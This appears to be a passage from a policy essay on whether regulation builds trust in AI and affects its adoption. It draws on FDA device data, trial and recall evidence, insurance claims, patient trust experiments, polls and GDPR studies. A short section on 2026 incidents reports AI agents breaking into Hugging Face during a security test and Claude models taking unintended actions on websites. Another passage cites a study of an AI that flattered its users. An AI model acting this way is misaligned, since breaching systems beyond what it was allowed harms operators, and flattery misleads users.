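The total for 2025 is three higher than Lee and Youn's because the FDA sometimes adds older decisions to the list. The FDA finds AI devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive. A product is counted again if an update needed a new authorisation, so there are fewer distinct products than entries.

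This growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that premarket review keeps firms from launching medical AI at all. Lee and Youn classed 474 of the 576 manufacturers as start-ups, although they judged the smaller ones only by founding year and type of name. The cost of review evidently did not keep small firms out, but it may have limited what they did next. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 68% of manufacturers have only one authorised device, though many of these firms may simply be young.

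A count of devices that passed review also cannot rule out that review deterred other applicants. AI improved so much over these years that the number of devices would have risen even if review had deterred half of the potential applicants. Nobody knows whether there would be 1,700 devices by now or 3,000 without review.

If review deters developers, the devices that never reach the market are probably the unusual ones, because the 510(k) route favors products that resemble existing ones. According to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, an ordinary 510(k) clearance took a median of 170.5 days in the second quarter of 2026, while the two De Novo devices took 328 and 485 days. Two devices are a very small sample, but their longer waits fit Stern's finding about the first device of each type.

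Generative AI is a more striking gap. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 1,016 authorisations up to December 2024 that found no device using a large language model. Developers may have held back because they did not know what evidence the FDA would want from software that can answer almost any question. The FDA (2026) did not publish a discussion paper on generative AI devices until August, when it asked for advice on how to assess their risks, test them and monitor them after sale. But many developers may have preferred to sell products that need no clearance, so hospitals may be using generative AI tools that are not on the FDA's list.

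### What the evidence behind clearance covers

The English trial of AI for sorting chest X-rays suggests that a tool can read scans accurately without helping patients. Evidence of accuracy is also much easier to find than evidence of benefit. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summaries and searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for published studies of outcomes.

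Only 34 devices were linked to registered trials. The main measure was accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit in 28 of the trials, and something like workflow in three. Only three trials set out to measure something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 had 500 participants or fewer.

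Counts are much higher when the criteria are less demanding. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reports that just over half of 903 devices had clinical performance studies available when the FDA cleared them. An earlier study described by MedTech Dive found that 22 devices had been tested in randomised trials.

| Evidence sought | Devices examined | Devices with the evidence |
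|---|---|---|
| Any clinical performance study available at clearance | 903 | 505 |
| A randomised trial | 292 with some validation data | 22 |
| A registered trial mainly about patient outcomes | 1,357 | 3 |

The figure of three is alarming but probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through the FDA's summaries, some of which they could not open, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. None of the 34 trials is recorded as taking place in a single country outside the United States, so they apparently do not include the large Swedish breast-screening trial, even though it used a product that the FDA has cleared.

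Many devices also don't need an outcome trial. About two-fifths of the radiology devices in Lee and Youn's count were general software for processing or managing images. A hospital can judge whether a program makes a scan sharper without waiting to see whether patients live longer. The figure of three would be more informative as a share of the devices that claim to change a diagnosis or treatment.

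It is also unclear whether AI devices are worse than other devices in this respect, because Abulibdeh and colleagues did not compare them. Most stents also reached the European market without a published trial.

The FDA may have seen more evidence than the public has. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, the researchers say that the lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep". But a hospital that can't read the results learns only that the FDA cleared the device. Carpenter and colleagues assume that buyers see the test results, which is far from true for most of these devices.

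Accuracy before sale does not guarantee that medical software will help patients, as older mammogram software shows. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) recall in *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims* that programs which marked suspicious areas were approved after studies suggested they could improve detection by up to 20%. Clinics adopted the programs, but later research found no tangible benefit to women. Radiologists had changed how they responded to the marks, and clinics had moved from film to digital images.

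The FDA had not cleared Epic's sepsis alert, which Abulibdeh and colleagues use as another warning about weak evidence. The alert is therefore a poor example of weak review and better illustrates what can happen when hospitals buy software that no regulator has examined.

### What better evidence would require

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose testing medical AI devices in three stages. Before clearance, developers would test a device on existing data from varied groups of patients. Around the time of clearance, they would study at least 500 patients in ordinary care, and afterwards run trials of patient outcomes with at least 2,000. Leaving the largest trials until after clearance would limit the delay.

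But a trial of 2,000 patients may be too small. Suppose that 5% of patients usually suffer a serious complication and an AI tool reduces this to 4%. A trial would need about 6,700 patients in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 1,000 in each group, it could reliably detect only a fall to about 2.6% or lower, a reduction of nearly half. Few medical tools are that effective, and a small firm would still pay a great deal for an inconclusive trial.

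A developer may also replace the version being tested before a large trial ends. It may be best to reserve outcome trials for tools that make important decisions, let several hospitals share the work, and run smaller checks after each substantial update.

### Why recalls are hard to read

Recalls seem to measure quality more directly. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study in which Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues examined 950 AI devices authorised through November 2024. Sixty of the devices had 182 recalls in total, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation.

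Dai and colleagues suspect that the 510(k) process misses early failures, and Dai says the vast majority of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. But the same is true of AI devices in general, so the lack of trials would count against untested devices only if tested ones were recalled less often. The timing of the recalls is also ambiguous, because the FDA had authorised many of these devices only a year or two before the study ended, leaving little time for a late recall.

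In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024, a method that allows for the shorter histories of newer devices. Firms recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days.

Among devices of the same age that had not yet been recalled, those with no information about clinical studies were about 39% more likely to be recalled soon than those with published studies (hazard ratio 1.39). The 95% credible interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, which means the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range under the model. The data are compatible with slightly fewer recalls among devices without information, no difference, or more than three times as many. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information was associated with a higher chance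 of recall, but 43 recalls are too few to establish this.

Devices that appeared in a tool for tracking safety reports had 4.28 times the recall hazard of others, with an interval from 1.01 to 13.10. The association partly reflects how recalls come about, since a report can prompt a manufacturer to look for a fault.

For the same reason, a recall can be a sign of a bad product or of hospitals and manufacturers doing their job. For example, five of 100 devices with good trials might have a serious fault, compared with 15 of 100 devices without trials. If hospitals watch the first group closely and find four of its faults, but find only three in the second group, the tested devices will have more recalls. Yet the untested group has three times as many faulty devices, 12 of them still undetected. Comparing recall rates would wrongly suggest that the untested devices are better.

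Something similar may explain why publicly traded companies accounted for more than 90% of recalls in Dai and colleagues' study, though they apparently made about 53% of the devices. Dai and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too quickly. But large companies' products are probably also in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault. A recall does not always take a product off the market; the manufacturer may only have to correct the software, and patients are better off if it does so quickly.

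### What insurance claims show about use

American doctors bill insurers with standard codes, some of which are specific to AI services. Wu and colleagues searched 16 billion claims from January 2015 to June 2023 for these codes. By the end of that period, the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices, but doctors could bill separately for only 16 AI procedures.

Only two procedures had more than 10,000 claims. One, with 67,306, uses a CT scan to estimate how well blood flows through the heart's arteries, as HeartFlow's product does. The other, with 15,097, screens for eye disease caused by diabetes. Twelve of the 16 procedures had 1,000 claims or fewer. There was only one American claim for software that finds spinal fractures on CT scans, the kind of software the five NHS hospitals had such trouble installing.

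More recent studies found that use grew quickly from a tiny base. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, examined claims for about 16 million adults with private insurance. Doctors billed for 335 AI services in 2018 and 6,939 in 2023. Over the six years, 8,272 patients, or about one in 1,900, received such a service, and the heart-scan analysis made up 75% of the services.

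For patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, radiologists billed for 1,507 AI services in 2018 and 53,586 in 2023. Morton reports in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* that the heart-scan analysis again accounted for most of the use, at 91% of the services Medicare paid for.

These figures greatly understate the use of medical AI. A hospital that buys software to put urgent scans first may treat it as a general expense and never bill a patient's insurer for it. AI built into a scanner usually isn't billed separately either. The claims show only that insurers pay separately for very few of the devices on the FDA's list.

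### Payment, workflow, evidence and regulation

When a device is little used, payment is a more plausible direct reason than premarket review, which the device has already passed. Morton's figures imply that Medicare paid for 78% of the AI services that radiologists billed from 2019 to 2022, but only 32% in 2023, when they billed almost twice as many as in the previous four years combined. The researchers could not see why Medicare refused the rest. They describe a patchwork of national and local coverage decisions.

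A refused claim still reflects use of the tool, since the radiologist had already provided the service, but it gives the clinic less reason to keep using it. Wu and colleagues explain that the American Medical Association gives many new procedures temporary codes, mainly to gather data on whether use is widespread enough to justify regular payment. A service may then need to be widely used before it is paid for, though clinics may not adopt it widely without payment.

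But payment does not fully explain use. In 2021 Medicare set a price of $930 for the heart-scan analysis and only $45 for the eye test, yet the eye test was the second most used. It gives a result without a specialist, so it may fit easily into an ordinary clinic. The median AI procedure in Wu and colleagues' study had also been billable for only about a year, so doctors may have needed more time to adopt these tools.

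The claims studies do not measure workflow, but the NHS programme's long delays despite central funding suggest that workflow matters a great deal.

Missing evidence could reduce use, because hospitals may refuse a tool, and insurers may refuse to pay for it, if they can't tell whether patients would benefit. Abulibdeh and colleagues, however, complain that insurers cover cleared devices regardless of the evidence, which leaves firms with little reason to run trials. Medicare's refusals suggest that this complaint is at least overstated. But no study here compares otherwise similar tools with strong and weak evidence, so it remains uncertain how much use would increase if trials were better.

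Sales efforts may matter too. *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Bergman, Patel and Shah, 2025) found that manufacturers gave $59.3 million to 46,315 clinicians in connection with AI devices between 2017 and 2023. Nearly all recipients were given food and drink, and some got much larger sums, such as consulting fees. After adjusting for other differences, Bergman and colleagues found that large hospitals were 76% more likely than small ones to have a clinician who received such a payment. HeartFlow was among the ten firms that paid the most.

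The payments may have increased use, or firms may have directed them to hospitals that were already using AI. HeartFlow had randomised trials, an established Medicare price and a sales force, so we can't tell from its success which mattered most.

Regulation may still affect use indirectly. The 510(k) route lets firms reach the market without the evidence that would convince a cautious hospital or insurer. Requiring more evidence could make each cleared device more useful to buyers, but it would also leave small firms with less money for installation and sales. These claims data cannot show which effect would be larger, because almost every device came through the same route.

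### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

In recent guidance, the FDA has mostly tried to make review easier for software that changes, or to remove low-risk software from review. Under a predetermined change control plan, a firm describes in its original application which updates it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the firm can make those updates without applying again. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, and in January 2025 it proposed broader guidance covering AI devices from design to monitoring after sale.

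IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, about 10%, had such a plan. That is fast uptake for a new procedure, but the count does not show whether the plans led to more or safer updates.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that helps clinicians make decisions. A 2016 law had excluded such software from the definition of a medical device if it met certain conditions, including that it does not analyse medical images and that it lets clinicians check the basis for its advice. The FDA's 2022 guidance generally required the software to offer a list of options to avoid regulation. Under the new version, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

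The FDA revised its wellness guidance at the same time. Makers of wearable devices can now offer estimates of measurements such as blood pressure without premarket review if the device is non-invasive, low-risk and meant only for general wellness. They still need authorisation to sell a device for diagnosing or treating a disease. Neither change exempts software that reads scans, so most of the AI devices on the FDA's list would still need review.

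The number of authorisations is a poor measure of these changes because it excludes software that is exempt from review. Authorisations could fall while clinicians gained more tools. They have not fallen so far, with 181 in the first half of 2026, slightly more than half the total for 2025. A proper test would compare the use and errors of newly exempt software with those of similar software still under review, but exempt software leaves much less of a public record.

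The FDA may issue more guidance, as AI is among its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Stern's evidence suggests that clear guidance could save developers months if the agency issues it before they design their trials.

The FDA is also starting to look more closely at devices after sale. In December 2026 ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice (ECRI, 2026). Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is seeking hospitals to help design the monitoring. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, advises buyers to decide beforehand how they will detect failures and who can switch a device off. Effective monitoring may at first increase recalls, even if the devices are no worse than before.

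## Whether regulation raises people's trust in AI

Survey experiments give better evidence than insurance claims on whether FDA review makes patients more willing to have AI involved in their care. A researcher can describe the same tool as approved in one case and unapproved in another, then compare people's answers. Insurance claims don't allow that comparison, because the devices billed for had generally passed review.

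### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature matters. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 3,000 American adults. Each person imagined going to a clinic with a rash, where a booth takes a photograph and an AI system makes a first diagnosis. They then chose between two versions of the visit, such as these:

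| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to train the AI | Mostly white, male and wealthy people | No information |
| How accurate the AI is | Beats specialists | Matches a general practitioner |
| Clinician present | Yes | No |
| FDA approved | No | Yes |
| Certified by the local hospital | Yes | No |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic | No | No |

Everyone made six such choices and rated how much they would trust the diagnosis from each visit, so the data cover 36,000 visits.

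Someone could pick the first visit for any of several reasons, so a single choice can't show whether FDA approval mattered. But the features vary at random, so over thousands of visits, those with FDA approval have about the same mix of clinicians, performance and training data as those without it. Any difference in how often people choose them is therefore due to the approval.

People chose visits with FDA approval about 55.5% of the time and visits without it about 44.5% of the time, a difference of 11.1 percentage points. The 55.5% figure understates how often people chose approval when they had the option, because in about half of the pairs both visits had it or neither did. When only one visit had approval, these figures imply that people chose that visit about 61% of the time.

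| Feature | Compared with | Increase in the chance of choosing a visit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| Representative training data | No information | 11.9 |
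| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | 11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | 7.8 |

The trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern. People cared most about performance, which is encouraging, because trust that falls when a system gets worse is warranted by Jacovi and Miller's test. However, the researchers told participants how well the AI performed, and real patients seldom have this information. Patients might therefore treat approval as a sign of good performance, which would make it matter more to them than it did here. Approval would matter less if nobody mentioned it to them, which Bracic and colleagues say is usually the case.

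### A regulator or a respected hospital

The FDA and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had the same effect on people's choices, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. A respected private examiner therefore seems able to give people as much confidence in AI as the state can.

Bracic and colleagues used the Mayo Clinic to represent proposed "assurance laboratories", which would test medical AI for developers. A new laboratory would not have the Mayo Clinic's reputation, so the result may not apply to other private certifiers. The experiment also can't show whether private certification could replace the FDA, because it did not estimate how the two work together.

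Certification by the local hospital added less than either, although a local test is the best way to find out whether a tool works on that hospital's patients. People may have responded more to the examiner's reputation than to the check's relevance.

A clinician's presence mattered more than any certificate, so a rule that a doctor must check the AI's work might reassure patients more than premarket review does. But it might protect them less, because the radiologists in the mammogram experiment often went along with wrong suggestions. Bracic and colleagues add that such a rule would limit the use of AI in places with too few doctors, where patients may need it most.

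### What patients do with an approval label

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. In the first of two experiments, 340 American patients compared 16 pairs of labels. A line about regulatory approval made them 19.3 percentage points more likely to trust a device, a larger effect than any other information had. It made them 13.3 points more likely to use the device, a smaller effect than information about a doctor's oversight, the device's accuracy or its advantage over ordinary care. Approval seems to have increased trust more than willingness to use the device, though the margins of error overlap slightly.

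In the second experiment, patients rated four labels one at a time. Approval roughly doubled the odds of a higher rating on whether the label gave all the information they needed, but it did not clearly change whether they thought the label helped them decide about using the device. This is a little worrying, because clearance often rests on weak evidence, and patients who feel fully informed have less reason to ask for more information.

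The average effect may also be smaller among the general public. Approval raised willingness to use the device by 19.9 points among patients who read health information easily and by only 5.8 points among those who found it harder. About 78% of the participants had a university degree.

*Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 982 Americans about an AI tool that helps doctors detect eye disease caused by diabetes. Two-thirds said it was fairly or very true that FDA approval was important to them. Those who were more comfortable with the tool, or with a hospital or private company developing it, were more likely to say so, although the researchers had expected approval to matter most to people who were nervous about AI. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of saying approval was important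 were less than half as high for Republicans as for Democrats, and about half as high for Black as for white respondents.

This may mean that approval reassures people who are already open to AI but does little to win over the rest. It could also be because some people tend to agree with any survey statement, since participants rated both their comfort and the importance of approval on the same scale, from "not at all true" to "very true". Participants were also not asked whether they would refuse an unapproved tool.

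### Experiments in which certificates made little difference

Approval and certification had less effect in some experiments that gave each person only one product to consider. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to hand to a financial adviser. One group had an AI adviser with no certificate, and a second had one certified by TÜV, an organisation Germans know for its car inspections. A third had an AI adviser that had been mathematically proved to work correctly, and a fourth had a human adviser.

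| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Average amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no certificate | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI, TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences between the AI advisers could easily be due to chance. But with only about 130 people in each group, the experiment could not reliably detect an increase in investment smaller than about €10,000. Participants also read that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. Few real labels carry such an explicit warning, and it may have cancelled much of the certificate's effect. Participants reacted far more strongly to learning whether the adviser had made or lost money than to the certificate.

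The word "trustworthy", which the European Commission often uses, may have little effect on its own either. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Calling the AI trustworthy rather than reliable did not significantly change how people judged particular situations.

The results may differ partly because a conjoint experiment shows two products side by side and lists approval on its own line, where people can hardly miss it. This is closer to how a hospital panel compares products than to what a patient sees at an appointment. Zhu and colleagues did find effects when patients rated one label at a time, but each patient saw four labels and could compare them from memory.

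Stated trust is also an unreliable guide to what people do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system that flattered them. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered their trust in the system but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. An approval label could similarly improve what people say about a product without changing whether they use it.

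### A market with good and bad AI systems

Most of these experiments measure whether trust rises but don't test whether the increase is warranted. Yet in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people with very high trust in an AI assistant were the most likely to rely on it when they shouldn't have, and people with low trust were more likely to ignore it when it could have helped.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested warranted trust more directly by building a small version of Akerlof's market for lemons. They paid 330 people for correct answers to 30 questions. Ten asked whether a picture showed skin cancer, ten whether to approve a loan and ten whether a hotel review was fake. For each question, participants could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Each question came with ten new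 systems, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Participants did not know how many, but they learned after each question whether the answer had been right. Some saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. A last group of 30 people, who faced nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good system for certain.

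Earlier studies suggest that people answer about 55% of such questions correctly on their own. The table compares that figure with the accuracy they could expect from AI, calculated from the experiment's design. The shares of decisions cover both people who saw accuracy scores and people who saw only names, because the two groups used AI about equally often.

| Lemons among ten systems | AI accuracy, choosing blindly | AI accuracy, choosing a high score | Decisions people gave to AI | Extra correct answers per ten from seeing scores |
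|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (may be chance) |

With three lemons, most people should have left every decision to AI, even without the scores, but they made 40% of the decisions themselves. With nine lemons, they should have avoided AI, but they still gave it a third of their decisions. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Their estimates hardly improved over the 30 questions, although they saw the result every time. Cardiologists also seem to have learned little about stents from ordinary use.

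The accuracy scores helped people choose better systems when they used AI, but did not lead them to use it significantly more often. People did about as well with six lemons and scores as with three lemons and no scores. Imperfect disclosure therefore roughly offset a doubling in the number of lemons, a benefit that adoption rates alone would not show.

Complete information did increase use. When nine of the systems were lemons, people who could identify the good one delegated 58% of their decisions to it and answered about three more of every ten questions correctly than people who saw only names. They made the other 42% of decisions themselves, although the AI was right far more often than they were likely to be. As a result, they answered about five fewer of the 30 questions correctly than if they had always delegated. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control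 and lingering distrust as possible reasons. Even if a regulator removed every doubt about quality, people would still leave some useful AI unused.

The experiment tested disclosure, not a ban on bad products, but the groups with fewer lemons resemble a market after a review has removed some bad products. Participants gave AI 60% of their decisions when there were three lemons and 48% when there were six. This modestly supports the defenders' claim that keeping bad products off the market brings in users. The difference might have been larger if participants in the groups with fewer lemons had been told that most of the systems were good.

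The experiment is much simpler than a real market. Its lemons did much worse than a coin toss, while a bad scan-reading tool may be right most of the time and so be much harder to spot. Developers could not change their prices or exaggerate their scores, and participants knew exactly how often a high score was misleading. The experiment therefore shows how people can use an honest label, but in a real market they would also have to decide whether to believe it.

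### Wanting rules and using AI

Polls consistently find strong support for regulating AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans want more regulation and 12% want less. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

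In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment from December 2025 in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, but in China it could be due to chance.

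People also preferred government regulation to self-regulation by technology firms, but only by about three points, and not when the proposals were about the workplace. This need not conflict with the Mayo Clinic's good result, because a hospital that examines someone else's product is not regulating itself. In Navigator Research's poll, Americans most trusted independent experts from outside both government and the AI industry to regulate AI.

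None of this shows that people would use AI more if governments regulated it. Navigator Research found that even the heaviest users want more regulation, but they evidently use AI without it. People may also want rules to restrain how others, such as employers or the police, use AI. Effective rules of this kind could satisfy the public while reducing adoption.

The survey evidence closest to the defenders' claim comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 72% of people in the institute's 2024 survey said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten points from about two years earlier. In late 2025, 89% of 1,928 British adults agreed that companies should not release AI products until someone had proved them safe, even if this slowed things down. Comfort may well lead to use, but people are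 not very good at predicting their own behaviour. Parker also notes that generative AI use was growing while Britain still had no general AI law.

The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* describes a survey of 1,001 people for the TÜV Association, whose members would gain from more certification. A law can hardly reassure people who don't know it exists, so if the 72% figure is right, the Act will have to affect most Germans' trust indirectly, through better products, visible labels or the confidence of hospitals and employers that know the law.

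### Whether trust in institutions carries over to products

If people trust a product because they trust its regulator, trust in the product should be higher among those who think well of the government. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, looked for this pattern among 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Participants rated DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and ChatGPT, its American rival, on a five-point scale for cognitive trust (belief in the chatbot's ability and reliability) and emotional trust (such as willingness to share their feelings with it). The table compares the ratings of people with low and high trust in the government's handling of AI.

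| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, low trust in government | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive trust, high trust in government | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Emotional trust, low trust in government | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Emotional trust, high trust in government | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

DeepSeek's advantage appears mainly among people who trust the government. But those people also rated ChatGPT higher than others did, even though access to ChatGPT is restricted in China and the government almost certainly doesn't endorse it. About half of their extra cognitive trust in DeepSeek also appears for ChatGPT, so that half may reflect a trusting disposition or a habit of giving high ratings.

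The rest could come from confidence in Chinese regulation or from patriotism. The study can't separate the two, because it surveyed people only once and the rules did not vary. Faith in the government also would not be enough to make such trust warranted. DeepSeek was the same product for everyone in the survey, so differences in its quality can't explain why some people trusted it more than others.

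If trust does carry over, distrust probably does too. Carpenter and colleagues predicted that approval gives buyers no extra confidence when they distrust the regulator. Republicans placed a lower value on FDA approval in a 2023 survey, which fits this prediction, although the survey didn't measure trust in the FDA directly.

### Before and after the incidents of 2026

Participants in these experiments saw a tool that either had approval or lacked it. None of the experiments compared a rule written before any harm with the same rule written after a scandal. Early rules might earn more trust because they prevent scandals, or less because people don't yet see the need for them.

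Recent incidents provide a rough test of whether visible problems with AI change what people think. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

Public opinion has not changed much so far. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many Americans were already pessimistic before the break-in, so opinion may have had less room to fall.

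Navigator Research found 66% support for more regulation, up six points from December 2025. That earlier figure dates from seven months before the first incident, so the increase may have other causes. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought so in a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre, but gives no earlier figure. The Quinnipiac and AP-NORC results were both published before Anthropic's report, so they don't reflect any reaction to it.

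## How firms responded to data protection law and AI law

Developers and investors can respond to a rule long before most of the public has heard of it. The best-studied precedent for AI law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU enacted in April 2016 and put into effect in May 2018. According to the NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, app developers had to ask customers' permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let customers see, correct and erase the data.

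### Venture funding after the GDPR

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) used difference-in-differences to compare investment in young European technology firms with investment in similar firms in the United States and the rest of the world. After May 2018, European firms raised money less often and in smaller amounts than the comparison firms. The drop was largest for newer firms, firms that depended on data and firms that sold to consumers.

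The size of the drop is less certain. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reports 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money per deal, based on an early version of the study. Together, these would mean total funding halved. But the early version also estimated that total funding fell by $3.38 million a week for each state and type of technology, from an average of $23.18 million, or about 15%. The estimates probably differ because the first two percentages give small and large deals equal weight, while a few large deals bring in most of the money. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* gives the published version's figure as a relative drop of 36%.

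Some of the money may have gone to the comparison group. Jia, Jin and colleagues found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018 and moved towards firms closer to home. Suppose investors put $100 million into European firms and $400 million into American ones, then moved $20 million from Europe to America. Total investment would stay the same, but European funding would fall by 20% and American funding would rise by 5%. The comparison would then show a European loss of about 25%, slightly more than the actual 20%.

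American investors who stayed in Europe relied more on sharing deals with European partners, which made up for part of the loss. In a revised version, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also report that Americans less often led these shared deals or invested alone. That could matter more than the money, because the lead investor usually does most of the vetting of a young firm.

The timing of the GDPR's effects on venture funding is the most useful result for anyone studying AI law. Jia, Jin and Wagman found much weaker effects in the two years between the law's enactment and its start date than afterward. Investors knew the text of the law during those years, but apparently they either did not expect it to matter or did not think about it until it applied. A study that stopped in early 2018 would have found little effect.

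### The missing apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They also modeled how developers decide to launch apps and how users choose among them. In the model, the GDPR reduces both app use and consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) by about a third in the long run.

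This is a rare attempt to count products that nobody launched. How serious the loss is depends on how well developers can predict success. Suppose developers launch 1,000 apps a year and 20 become popular. If a law halves the number of launches, users may lose none of the 20 when developers can tell in advance which apps will fail, but about ten when nobody can tell. In the fixed-cost example, a new expense removed only the least profitable tools because developers could predict their profits. When they can't, the same expense also removes some of the best products.

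A University of Oxford (2022) response argues that the study probably overestimates how many apps the GDPR drove out, because it has no control condition and lacks a key variable. The Play Store is worldwide, so there was no obvious group of similar apps that the law left alone. Google also removes outdated and low-quality apps on its own initiative, and a large clear-out in 2018 would look just like an effect of the GDPR. The objection is weaker for the fall in new apps, because removing old apps does not directly stop developers from launching others. But Google can also make it harder to publish an app, and without a comparison group nobody can separate the effect of Google's policies from that of the GDPR.

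The estimated loss of a third of consumer surplus is open to the same doubts, because the model relies on an estimate of how much the GDPR discouraged launches. That figure also leaves out the value of better privacy, as Janßen and colleagues acknowledge. According to the NBER, European apps became less intrusive. If people care a lot about how apps use their data, the remaining apps were better products, and total use is a poor measure of what users gained or lost.

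### Whether people became more willing to share data

Defenders of the GDPR hoped people would share data more willingly once they had control over it. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment by Miguel Godinho de Matos and Idris Adjerid at a large European telecommunications company. When the company asked for permission as the GDPR requires, customers agreed to more uses of their data than before, though they still tended to refuse sensitive or open-ended ones. The company's sales also rose, because it could send personalised offers to more people.

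The economists Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found the opposite at online travel sites, where the number of consumers the sites could observe fell by about 12.5% after the GDPR took effect. The two results are compatible because the telecommunications company was asking existing customers for permissions many of them had never given, while the travel sites had been tracking visitors by default and now had to let them refuse. A consent rule can therefore raise or lower the amount of data people share, depending on what firms did before it.

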